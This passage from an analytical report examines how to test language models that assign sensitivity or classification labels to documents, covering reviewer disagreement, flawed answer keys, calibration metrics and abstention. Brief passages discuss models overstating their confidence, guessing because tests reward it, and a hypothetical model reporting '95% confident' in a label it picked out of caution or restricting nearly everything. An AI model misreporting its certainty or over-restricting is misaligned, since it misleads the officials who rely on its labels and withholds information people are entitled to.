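The test simplified the legal question. Annotators judged each sentence alone and labeled it deliberative only if it would be so in any context. A real reviewer would read the whole memo, partly to find out whether the decision was still open. The wording of the sentences that every method got right also made the label fairly obvious. Among the deliberative ones, 85% contained a word such as "I" or "we", compared with 35% of the others, and 75% contained a verb such as "could" or "should", compared with 17%.

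Like Branting and colleagues, Larooij and Graus left out a fifth batch because only 8% of its sentences were deliberative. An agency can't leave out such files. Gemini with the plain question, or Qwen with its best prompt, would have a precision of only about 20% at that 8% base rate if their error rates stayed the same.

### Stronger models and other labels

All of these models are small or old compared with the best available in late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do. The closest test of larger models is in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026). Four commercial models from 2025 and a version of Qwen that Dobrovolskyi trained for the task each sorted 1,000 artificial documents into seven categories, including medical, financial, confidential and safe.

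The commercial models labelled 75% to 80% of the documents correctly, and the trained model labelled 95% correctly. The commercial models' main fault was over-labelling. Claude Opus 4 gave 22% of the safe documents a more sensitive label, Claude Sonnet 4 33%, GPT-5 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 63%. The trained model did this for 2%.

These rates probably overstate the problem. Dobrovolskyi designed some of the safe documents to look dangerous, and created both the training data and the test. The trained model had also been trained with the exact prompt used in the test, while the others had not. The three commercial models tested on 80 real, harmless cybersecurity publications from a US standards agency falsely flagged only 8% to 11% of them.

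The test provides little evidence about secrecy levels, because "Confidential" was a single category that covered everything from internal company papers to military orders. Dobrovolskyi listed "TOP SECRET markings" as typical content, so models may have recognised such documents by reading the marking. When the models had to choose among 51 finer categories, the trained model was right on 48% of documents and the commercial ones on 12% to 23%. Some of the errors occurred because GPT-5 often invented its own categories. An invented label would still be an error for an agency, but a program could easily catch it.

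For company documents, researchers have studied whether models leak information more than whether they can label it. *CI-Work* (2026) gave nine models office tasks that required them to pass on some information and hold back sensitive details. The rate of violations ranged from 16% for DeepSeek-R1 to 51% for Grok-3. A model could fail because it didn't recognise a detail as sensitive, or because it did and shared the detail anyway, so these rates don't measure how well models label information. The privacy ratings described earlier do test judgement, but not against officials' labels.

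No one appears to have published a test in which a leading 2026 model receives a classification guide and has to label individual paragraphs Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, or a test that uses a company's own labels on its real files. Agencies and companies may have run such tests privately. Outsiders would struggle to because, as Dobrovolskyi pointed out, classified material is by definition unpublished and sensitive business files are proprietary. Researchers could reasonably use declassified documents with the paragraph marks removed instead, as long as they also had the guide that was in force when officials wrote the documents.

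## Which label counts as correct when officials disagree?

The tests described so far use officials' or reviewers' labels as the answer key, so a model loses a point whenever it corrects one of their mistakes.

### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose every paragraph is either sensitive or harmless. The reference labels are right 90% of the time, a model is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The two agree when both are right (0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855) and also when both are wrong (0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005), because there is only one wrong label to choose. The model therefore scores 86%. A perfect model would score only 90%. In general, if the reference is right with probability r and the model with probability m,

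score = rm + (1 − r)(1 − m).

Mistakes are seldom independent, though. A model trained on officials' labels learns their habits, and even an untrained one may stumble over the same paragraphs. Here are four models tested on 1,000 paragraphs, of which officials mislabelled 100:

| Model | Paragraphs labelled correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every official label | 900 | 100% |
| Copies half of the officials' mistakes and makes no others | 950 | 95% |
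| Corrects all of the officials' mistakes but makes 50 of its own | 950 | 85% |
| Makes no mistakes | 1,000 | 90% |

The least accurate model gets the top score. The two middle models are equally accurate, but their scores differ by ten points because one makes the same mistakes as the officials.

A model that scores 86% could therefore have a true accuracy anywhere from 76% to 96%. The score means that the model and the officials disagreed on 140 of the 1,000 paragraphs. At best, the officials' 100 mistakes were all among those 140, and the model was wrong about only the other 40. At worst, the officials were right about all 140 and the model repeated their 100 mistakes elsewhere, so it was wrong about 240. Nobody knows how many of the WikiLeaks cables officials mislabelled, but if it was a tenth, the 89% that Zainab and colleagues reported for BERT would fit any true accuracy from 79% to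 99%.

When sensitive paragraphs are rare, a much better answer key can distort a model's measured recall just as badly. Suppose 200 of 10,000 paragraphs are sensitive. Officials catch 180 of them and wrongly mark 98 harmless ones (1%), so their labels are 98.8% accurate. But their answer key marks 278 paragraphs as sensitive. A perfect model would flag only 180 of those, so its measured recall would be 65%.

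*Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) describes a 2009 competition for software that searches legal documents. On four topics, the best entries at first seemed to have a recall below 20%. After a senior reviewer settled the disputed labels, the estimate rose to about 80%.

### Two lawyers, 447 paragraphs

The best direct measurement of disagreement about an exemption comes from Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021), in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*. They built the collection of Clinton White House files that Larooij and Graus later used in another form. Baron, a specialist in the Freedom of Information Act, and a second lawyer separately judged whether the privilege for internal deliberation protected each of 447 paragraphs.

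The two lawyers agreed on 372 of 447 paragraphs, or 83%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67. In 69 of the 75 disagreements, only the second lawyer considered the paragraph exempt. Many of these paragraphs came from talking points written for officials about to speak in public, and the lawyers applied different law to them. Two federal court decisions from 2018 had pointed in opposite directions on whether the privilege covers such talking points.

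They then met and settled every case. Baron changed 60 labels and the second lawyer changed 15. The second lawyer's initial labels would score 83% against Baron's initial labels, but 97% against the labels they agreed on. Baron initially missed 58 of the 222 paragraphs that both finally considered exempt.

The team also trained simple classifiers on one set of files and tested them on another. The files belonged to two White House officials, Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, and Cynthia Rice. The table gives the best F1 score in each case, and the score for marking every paragraph exempt:

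| Test files and labels | What differed in training | Training matched | Training differed | Everything marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's files, Baron's labels | Kagan's files | 71 | 57 | 39 |
| One batch of Kagan's files, second lawyer's labels | Other Kagan files, Baron's labels | 82 | 78 | 68 |
| Other Kagan files, Baron's labels | The first batch, second lawyer's labels | 70 | 53 | 48 |

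(The 70 comes from a test on all of Kagan's files, so that row is only a rough comparison.)

The classifiers clearly did worse when the owner of the files changed. The effect of changing the reviewer is harder to judge, because the files and their topics changed at the same time. It also varied by classifier, with one scoring almost as well when the labels came from the other lawyer and another falling from 78 to 45 on the same test. The matched scores are probably a little too high, because paragraphs from one document could appear in both training and testing. The paragraphs also included e-mail headers and signature blocks, which are easy to label correctly. When Baron and colleagues removed those, none of the classifiers they reported for the changed conditions scored higher than marking everything would.

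A current language model can label documents without first being trained on one lawyer's decisions. Scoring it still requires a person's labels, and on talking points the score would depend on which lawyer supplied them.

### Officials who disagree with themselves

Roger Christman, Virginia's senior state records archivist, reviewed 401,960 e-mails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration and decided which records to restrict. At least two years later, Cormack and Grossman had him label 2,798 of the e-mails again without seeing his earlier decisions. Of the records he restricted in at least one review, he restricted an estimated 64% in both.

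He then reviewed the conflicting cases a third time. Judged by the final labels, his original review had found 98% of the records that needed restricting, but about a quarter of the records he had restricted did not need it. One careful expert made all of these decisions under one set of rules, with no other agency involved.

A program trained on Christman's first decisions about the e-mails had a 68% overlap with them, slightly higher than his own second review had. Its overlap with the second review was only 56%, so some of what it learned was probably specific to how he happened to judge the e-mails the first time.

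Different people usually agree less than this. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collects earlier results in which professional reviewers overlapped by only 16% to 35%. Those reviewers were deciding whether documents were relevant to a request, which may be a vaguer question than whether an exemption applies.

The evidence on national security information is mostly anecdotal. The National Security Archive's *Redactions Declassified File* (2019) collects documents that agencies have released in conflicting versions. A White House official reviewed the same electronic message twice within weeks, making different deletions each time and classifying both sets as Secret. A memo on whether the killings in Rwanda amounted to genocide was released in full in 2001. In 2003 a State Department reviewer withheld the last paragraph on national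 security grounds. In 2007 another reviewer released that paragraph but withheld doubts about the death toll as internal deliberation. In 2012 the Clinton Library restored the doubts and withheld the last paragraph again. The Archive campaigns against secrecy and picked striking cases, so these examples don't show how often reviewers disagree.

In 2008 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence compared U.S. intelligence agencies' classification guides and found "no common understanding of classification levels", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Intelligence Agencies Rethink Classification Policy*. The guides also gave no consistent account of what separates damage from serious damage. Two analysts at different agencies could therefore follow their own guides and still label the same report differently.

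### What the text leaves out

Reviewers also disagree because they know different things. Some missing context is easy to supply, and some is harder. When Baron and colleagues added 286 paragraphs from documents that no reviewer would consider exempt, such as newspaper articles, the classifiers scored lower because they saw each paragraph alone. A model that sees the whole document should recognise a newspaper article immediately.

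**Facts already public.** In October 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. The State Department published the full message in 1996. According to the National Security Archive, Defense Department reviewers blacked out the missiles' location in 2009, although a note on the document recorded that the message had been public. A model that could search official publications would probably have left the location visible. Searching the news is riskier, because a leak does not declassify anything. The CIA's internal study *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (1976) gave the example of the ship Glomar Explorer. People around the world knew of the agency's connection with the ship, but the government would not officially acknowledge it. Someone would have to tell the model about that policy, because news reports would suggest that the connection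 was no longer secret.

The privilege for internal deliberation lapses 25 years after an agency creates a record, so a program needs only the date to apply that rule. It is much harder to tell whether old information is still sensitive. *Declassification at the Pentagon* (2020), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, describes a 1960s defence memorandum on nuclear targeting. Reviewers had released most of it by about 1996, but the Joint Staff later decided that much of it was still sensitive. The blogger thought this absurd, and may be right. To check, a model would need to know whether today's planners still use any of the methods in the memorandum, and the Joint Staff is unlikely to give it that information.

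**Another agency's interests.** In the files that agencies withdrew from the National Archives, the CIA sometimes objected only to a name on a document's distribution list, which looked like any other name to a State Department reviewer. A model could find such names by matching them against a list of the CIA's protected names, but that list would be far more sensitive than most of the records, so the CIA would have good reason to keep it off another department's computers. The State Department's model could instead learn which features indicate that a document needs the CIA's opinion, and send such documents to the CIA.

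**The compilation effect.** The CIA study considered whether the agency's telephone book should be Secret even if it named only employees who worked there openly. Each entry is harmless on its own, but the complete book could show how many people work in each office. The study accepted that a combination can deserve a label that none of its parts does, but warned that this argument is often "specious", particularly for lists. The current executive order allows classification on this basis only if the combination reveals an additional connection that itself meets the test for classification.

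A model that reads one paragraph at a time will miss this effect. A model that can search the whole archive might do better than an analyst who has read only a fraction of it. It could not try every combination, since 10,000 paragraphs make about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three, but it could gather everything about one person or project and check that material together. It would still have to estimate what a foreign intelligence service already knows. If it overestimates this, nearly any fact could be the missing piece, and the model will restrict nearly everything.

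### Is the official right by definition?

Arguably, sensitivity is whatever an authorised official decides, so the official labels can't be wrong and a model should be judged on how well it predicts them. Aftergood (2011), who ran the Federation of American Scientists' project on secrecy, noted that the main condition for classifying information is that an authorised official "determines" that disclosure could cause damage. If the official's judgement reflects bias, inertia or wrong information, the classification order "has nothing to say about that", according to the Federation's *IG Says Homeland Security Secrecy Program is in Good Shape*.

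The view is somewhat persuasive. The ambassador knows the palace and the talks, and is responsible for the result. The harm is also only a probability, so if a released paragraph causes no trouble, that doesn't prove it was safe to release.

Officials with authority can contradict each other, so their decisions don't always settle which label is correct. In 2009 the interagency appeals panel released a 1969 Joint Chiefs of Staff memo in full. Pentagon reviewers later withheld almost all of another copy, according to Unredacted's *Declassification at the Pentagon II* (2020).

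Some labels also break the rules that give officials the authority to classify. In 2011 the National Security Agency announced that it had declassified a 200-year-old book on cryptography. According to the Los Angeles Times' *When secrecy gets out of hand* (2011), the book was already on Google Books and had never met the standards for classification.

Almost every label is derivative, meaning that it applies an earlier classification decision. If the classification guide lists an item as Confidential and an analyst marks it Secret, the analyst has made a mistake that anyone with the guide can check. An official could plausibly be right by definition only when making an original decision, and only within the limits of the order.

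Within those limits there may be no single correct label. The order says that officials "may" classify information that meets the test but never requires them to, as Secrecy News (2013) emphasised. The ambassador could lawfully mark the remark about the crown prince Confidential or leave it unclassified. An evaluation that accepts only one of these labels will penalise a model for a lawful answer. It would be fairer to ask the people who write the answer key whether the rules require a restriction, forbid it or leave a choice, and to count errors only where there is no choice.

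Secrecy News argued for a broader idea of error. It said the CIA's use of waterboarding was overclassified, even though it met the order's test, because secrecy kept the public from consenting to a major change in policy. That may well be right, but it is a complaint about the officials who made the decision, and an analyst or a model that marked the memos Unclassified would have been overruling them.

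The Federation of American Scientists also called consistency "at most a secondary virtue". If a secrecy policy is poorly justified, the public is better off when officials apply it unevenly. A model that followed such a policy perfectly would eliminate the disclosures that uneven application allows.

### A better test

A better test would start with real files and keep their natural base rate, but this makes recall hard to measure precisely. If 2% of paragraphs are sensitive, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 sensitive ones, and a model that finds 18 of them could have a true recall from about 68% to 99%. Cormack and Grossman dealt with a similar problem by sampling disagreements heavily and then weighting each group by its size in the whole collection. An agency could do the same with paragraphs that the model or the original official marked as sensitive. It would also need a good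 sample of the paragraphs that neither marked, because these would include any sensitive ones that both missed.

The testers should remove the official markings and hold out the most recent documents, so that they test the model on events and rules that were not in its training data. They should also hold out all the files of some offices, because the classifiers performed much worse when the owner of the records changed.

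The model and the people writing the answer key should get the same material: the whole document, the guide in force, a record of official releases, and the date as of which to judge. Running the model again with only the paragraph would show how much the context helps, which Larooij and Graus left open.

At least three experts, from more than one agency, should independently label each paragraph and write down their reasons. Two experts who both write "Secret" may be protecting different things, and a model can reach the right label for a bad reason. The 2008 intelligence review similarly recommended that officials state whether the sensitivity lay in the content, the source, the method, or the date or place of collection.

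Using several models as the panel would be cheaper, but their agreement could be misleading. When Meisenbacher and colleagues had people and models rate the privacy of texts, agreement was 0.39 among the people and 0.84 among the proprietary models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those models may well have learned from much of the same text, so they could share mistakes.

The experts would then discuss the paragraphs that divided them, as the two lawyers did, but the testers should keep the original votes. One expert may give way out of politeness or deference to rank, and a two-to-one split helps show how hard the paragraph is. The experts should also recheck paragraphs where they were unanimous but the model disagreed, without knowing which label came from the model. As Cormack and Grossman pointed out, when a model appears to be wrong, sometimes the reviewer made the mistake.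 The experts should also recheck some paragraphs where the model and all the experts agreed. If they rechecked only the disagreements, they would correct only the mistakes that count against the model, and its score would be too high.

The results should give the model's score on paragraphs where the experts agreed separately from its score on paragraphs where they disagreed. To know what score to expect, the testers can score each expert against the others. If the experts average 85%, a model that scores 86% is doing about as well as another expert would.

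The cost of this work would not be prohibitive. If an expert needs a minute for each paragraph, three experts could label 2,800 paragraphs in a combined 140 hours, plus the time for writing reasons and for discussion. Access is a harder problem, because outside researchers would have to use declassified files. An expert who reads a 1970s cable today knows how the negotiations ended, which the official who labelled it did not know.

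## Does a language model's stated confidence match how often it is right?

Weighing the costs of errors is only possible if the labeller knows how likely each label is to be right. A language model will give a number when someone asks for one, but the number helps only if it matches how often the model is right. A labeller with that property is calibrated: of the labels it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are correct. In the usual formal definition, which *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) sets out, a labeller with confidence c is calibrated if

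P(label is correct | c = q) = q

for every value of q.

With only two labels, one confidence figure gives the probability of both. A model that labels a paragraph harmless with 98% confidence is giving a 2% chance that it is sensitive. With four levels, "Confidential, 60%" doesn't show whether the other 40% belongs to Unclassified or to Secret, and those two mistakes have very different consequences. An agency that wants to weigh those consequences should therefore ask for a probability for each level.

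### Ten documents

Suppose a model assigns one of the four levels to ten documents. It is 90% confident in five of its labels and 60% confident in the other five:

| Documents | Stated confidence | Label | Squared error for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 90% | Wrong | 0.81 |
| 6 and 7 | 60% | Right | 0.16 |
| 8 to 10 | 60% | Wrong | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares average confidence with the share of correct labels in each group, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The model is right on 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, so

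ECE = 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.80| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225.

Lower scores are better on both measures. Ten documents are far too few for a real test. If the model had been right about document 5, it would have been underconfident in the first group instead of overconfident, and the ECE would still be 0.15. The ECE also depends on how the tester groups the answers, which is partly why *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on the Brier score.

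### Calibrated and useless

Suppose a second model also gets six of the ten labels right but states 60% confidence for every document. Its ECE is zero, but a reviewer can't use its confidence to choose which labels to check. With the first model, a reviewer who checked the five documents with lower stated confidence would find three of the four mistakes.

A common measure of this ability is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model's AUROC is 0.71, and the second's is 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score reflects both qualities. The second model scores 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's 0.225. Correcting the first model's confidences to 80% and 40% would improve its score to 0.20.

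The program that labels every paragraph "harmless" would also be perfectly calibrated if 2% of paragraphs were sensitive and it stated 98% confidence each time. Its Brier score would be about 0.02, which looks excellent even though the program would miss every sensitive paragraph.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, where they trained a small model to predict which maths problems it could solve. One version predicted that it could solve 82.4% of them, close to the true 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its individual predictions were right, fewer than if it had predicted success every time.

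A tester with labelled examples can correct confidence scores that are too high or too low, but the correction can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gave them all the same score, as Gupta found with the help desk requests.

### Scoring rules that reward a truthful number

A scoring rule is proper if a labeller gets its best average score by stating the probability that its evidence supports. Suppose the evidence makes a label 60% likely to be right and the model states q. Its expected Brier score is

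0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.6)²,

which is lowest when q is 0.6. Stating 90% would make the score worse by 0.09 on average.

Squaring the difference between the stated confidence and the result makes this score proper. Without the square, the expected penalty would be 0.6 − 0.2q, and the model would do best by stating 100%. ECE isn't proper either, because a labeller can get close to zero by always stating its average accuracy. The logarithmic score is also proper, and it gives an infinite penalty for a wrong answer at 100% confidence, so an agency that particularly fears confident mistakes might prefer it.

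### Where the number comes from

There are three common ways to get a confidence from a language model, and each measures something different.

**Token probabilities.** A model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the next token is the label, the probability of "Secret" can serve as the model's confidence in that label. This probability measures how strongly the model favours the word at that point, so after a page of reasoning that concludes "Secret", it will be close to 100%, even if the reasoning could easily have reached a different label. Many commercial providers don't let customers see these probabilities.

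The confidence a model states when asked may reflect the wording of the request as well as the evidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from the user. It might therefore help to have a model rate a label in a fresh conversation, as if someone else had assigned it.

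**Agreement.** A program can ask a model the same question ten times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence, so seven answers of "Secret" give 70%. This measures how stable the answer is. A model that has learned to mark any mention of a lawsuit Secret may do so all ten times, even when that label is wrong. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, called agreement at best an indirect proxy for correctness. Asking ten times also takes about ten times as much computation as asking once.

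None of the three methods is clearly best. Yang and colleagues compared ways of predicting which maths problems a small model could solve. They scored each method by averaging its F1 over solvable and unsolvable problems. The lowest token probability in an answer scored 0.76, agreement among five answers scored 0.78, and agreement after grouping the five answers by meaning scored 0.75. Untrained methods that used only the question scored at most 0.57, which suggests that it helps to let a model attempt a label before estimating its confidence.

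### How well recent models do

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a confidence from 0 to 100. A quarter of the questions were maths, a quarter were spatial puzzles and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on a certain day. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

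This table shows some of the results. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the Brier score each model would have got if it had always given its average accuracy as its confidence.

| Who answered | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
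| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models' stated confidence clearly helped predict whether they were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was no better a predictor than using the same confidence for every answer, and Flash-Lite's was worse than that, although Flash-Lite is the newer model. An agency can't assume that a new or accurate model is well calibrated.

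The test probably makes ranking answers by confidence look easier than it would be in an archive. A model could do much of the ranking by recognising the unknowable questions and stating 25% confidence for those. (The models stated 25% too readily, as they were right on those questions far more than a quarter of the time.) Paragraphs in an archive rarely fall into such obvious groups. Developers have since released stronger models, so the order of the tested models is less useful than the size of the differences between them.

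Longer reasoning helped only a little. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort, and the scores varied by about 0.01 between runs.

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how assertively models word their reasoning. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 63% of olympiad maths problems right and 6% of the questions in a very hard expert exam. The average assertiveness of its reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.83 on the maths problems to 0.68 on the exam. An official who read such reasoning to judge whether to trust a label would get little warning that the model was likely to be wrong.

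### What training does to confidence

Developers first train a model to predict text and score its predictions with the logarithmic rule. This rule is proper, meaning that predicting the true probabilities gives the best expected score, so the resulting base model tends to be well calibrated. OpenAI showed this for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in 2023. It also showed that calibration was worse after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

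If the reward in training depends only on whether the answer is right, overconfidence does not lower the model's reward. In experiments for *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this kind of training raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so its confidence scores also became less useful for telling its answers apart.

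*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found no well-calibrated answers for reinforcement learning to strengthen among 64 answers per question from models that had not yet had this training. Rewards that include the Brier score can improve calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested three small models and found that rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence.

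Some of the calibration error that training adds is easy to correct. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four small open models on 500 multiple-choice questions. Preference training, which teaches a model to write answers that judges prefer, raised overconfidence by 9.3 percentage points but hardly changed accuracy. The models still ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as before, and rescaling all the probabilities by a single factor removed nearly all the added calibration error.

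Results are mixed for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), models that had supervised training after reinforcement learning had an average ECE of 0.034, compared with 0.135 for the version trained by reinforcement learning. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), supervised training of the open model Tülu 3 raised confident errors from 63 to 258 (from 0.28% to 1.16% of answers). The effect may depend on the examples, so an agency that trains a model on its own cables should measure calibration again after training.

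### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models learn to guess because of how they are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know", so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods.

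They proposed telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as two.)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many mistakes as GPT-5-mini.

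They also told four leading models the penalties in advance. All four declined more questions as the penalty rose, but at penalties of three and nine points they would have scored higher by never answering. This means they were right on fewer than 75% of the questions they answered at the three-point penalty, and fewer than 90% at the nine-point penalty.

The argument about incentives is convincing, but neither paper reports retraining a model under the new marking scheme, so we don't know how much of the guessing comes from the tests. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that a penalty gives a model an incentive to use its probability of being right, but doesn't ensure that it can estimate that probability accurately. How often Moon's small models declined to answer depended little on the threshold and much more on whether the prompt told them to reply with either an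 answer or "I abstain".

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) concerns the probabilities that a base model gives to whole texts, not its confidence in a label, though the title seems to imply that calibration itself causes errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* pointed out that a model can avoid these errors if it can say "I don't know".

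Tests of sensitivity labelling can also reward guessing, because accuracy and F2 give no credit for answering "unsure". Under F2, this guessing means labelling too much as sensitive.

### What honesty adds

A model's stated confidence is honest if it reflects the evidence the model has about the paragraph it is labeling, rather than an aim of seeming safe or sure. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model labels a set of paragraphs three times: from the text alone, then with the classification guide, and then with a list of official releases as well. It is right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, but states 70% confidence each time. It is calibrated overall, because it is right 70% of the time on average, but its confidence doesn't change with the evidence. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) therefore adds a second requirement, that new evidence should change a model's confidence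 by as much as it changes the model's chance of being right.

A model can also be honest but badly calibrated. If its internal confidence in the label "Secret" is 95%, then "95%" is an honest report, even if such labels are right only 60% of the time. To check for honesty, a tester has to compare the model's stated confidence with some measure of its internal confidence.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's corrected token probabilities, an internal measure of confidence, strongly predicted whether its answers were right. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a finding by Miao and Ungar that models represent how likely they are to be right separately from the confidence they state. Different internal measures can also disagree. Gani and colleagues scored how closely the small DeepSeek model's assertiveness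 matched its internal confidence, with 1 as a perfect match. They got 0.77, 0.78 or 0.66, depending on the internal measure. This disagreement makes it hard to be sure that a model is reporting its confidence dishonestly.

When a model chooses a needlessly high label, readers may not see that it was unsure. Under the earlier table of harms, Secret had the lowest expected harm for the paragraph about the kingdom's tariff position, although Confidential was twice as likely to be right. If the model outputs only "Secret", readers can't distinguish this paragraph from the one about the clerk, where Secret is almost certainly right. If it adds "95% confident", it falsely claims that the evidence strongly supports a label it chose out of caution. Analysts who later copy the label won't pass on the doubt. An honest output would give the probability of each level and separately recommend handling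 the paragraph as Secret because a leak would be very harmful. The Commerce Department's mark "Pending Classification Review" does something similar for people.

### What is the model unsure about?

A single number also doesn't show why the model is unsure. The model may be unsure because it doesn't know how many clerks work in the minister's private office, a fact the embassy could check with a phone call.

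Doubt about the rule can remain when every fact is known, as it did for the two lawyers who reviewed the Clinton files. A reviewer could ask whoever wrote the guide to clarify it, but gathering more facts about the paragraph being labeled would not help. If five experts split three to two on a paragraph's label, it isn't clear what being right would mean. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) describes a logical flaw in using ECE when people can reasonably disagree, and a proposal to compare a model's probabilities with estimates of how people's answers divide. The ideal output for the paragraph that split the experts would then be 60% for one label and 40% for the other.

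Doubt about future harm is the hardest to check. Nobody can look up how the palace will react to the remark about the crown prince, and if the embassy withholds the remark, it will never find out. If the embassy releases it and nothing happens, an estimate of a 10% risk could still have been right. Testers could compare the model's estimates with those of several diplomats, but that wouldn't show whether harm occurs as often as the model predicts.

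A model could report these doubts separately, for example "90% sure that the guide covers this, but unsure whether the ministry has already announced it". The reviewer would then know whom to ask. Researchers would need to test whether models can do this accurately.

### No published test on sensitivity labels

No one appears to have published a study of how well calibrated models are when they label sensitive information. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance* may offer the closest evidence, because it tested models partly on content moderation (judging whether a text is harmful). Models trained by reinforcement learning were more accurate but stayed overconfident, while those with supervised training were much better calibrated. Like sensitivity labeling, moderation applies written rules to text, but it doesn't usually depend on what a foreign government already knows.

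A test on real labels would have to account for mistakes in those labels. In the earlier example, a model that was right 95% of the time agreed with the officials on only 86% of the paragraphs. If it stated 95% confidence each time, it would look overconfident by nine points, while a model that had learned the officials' habits might look perfectly calibrated.

The test would also need many documents, because errors in small probabilities are hard to detect. Suppose a model gives some paragraphs a 1% chance of being sensitive. To check that estimate to within half a percentage point, testers would need about 1,500 such paragraphs, all with reliable labels.

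They would then have to repeat the test for other kinds of files. Moon corrected models' confidence using one set of trivia questions, then had a program use the corrected scores to choose which questions to answer in another set. At a confidence threshold of 75%, the program answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had answered none. Corrections based on declassified cables from the 1970s could fail in the same way on cables from 2026.

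## Can language models tell which items to leave to a person?

A model that makes many mistakes can still be useful if it abstains on the items it would get wrong and passes them to a person. Coverage is the share of items that the model labels itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those items. Comparing two models requires both measures. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has a lower selective risk, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

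Suppose a model labels ten paragraphs and a program ranks them by the model's confidence. The labels in fifth, eighth and tenth place are wrong.

| The model keeps | Coverage | Mistakes | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| Top 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| Top 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| Top 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| All 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

With coverage on the horizontal axis, this risk–coverage curve stays at zero risk up to 40% coverage, then jumps to 20% risk, falls to 14% and rises unevenly to 30%. A perfect ranking would put the three wrong labels last, so the curve would stay at zero up to 70% coverage. It would still end at 30%, because full coverage includes all three wrong labels.

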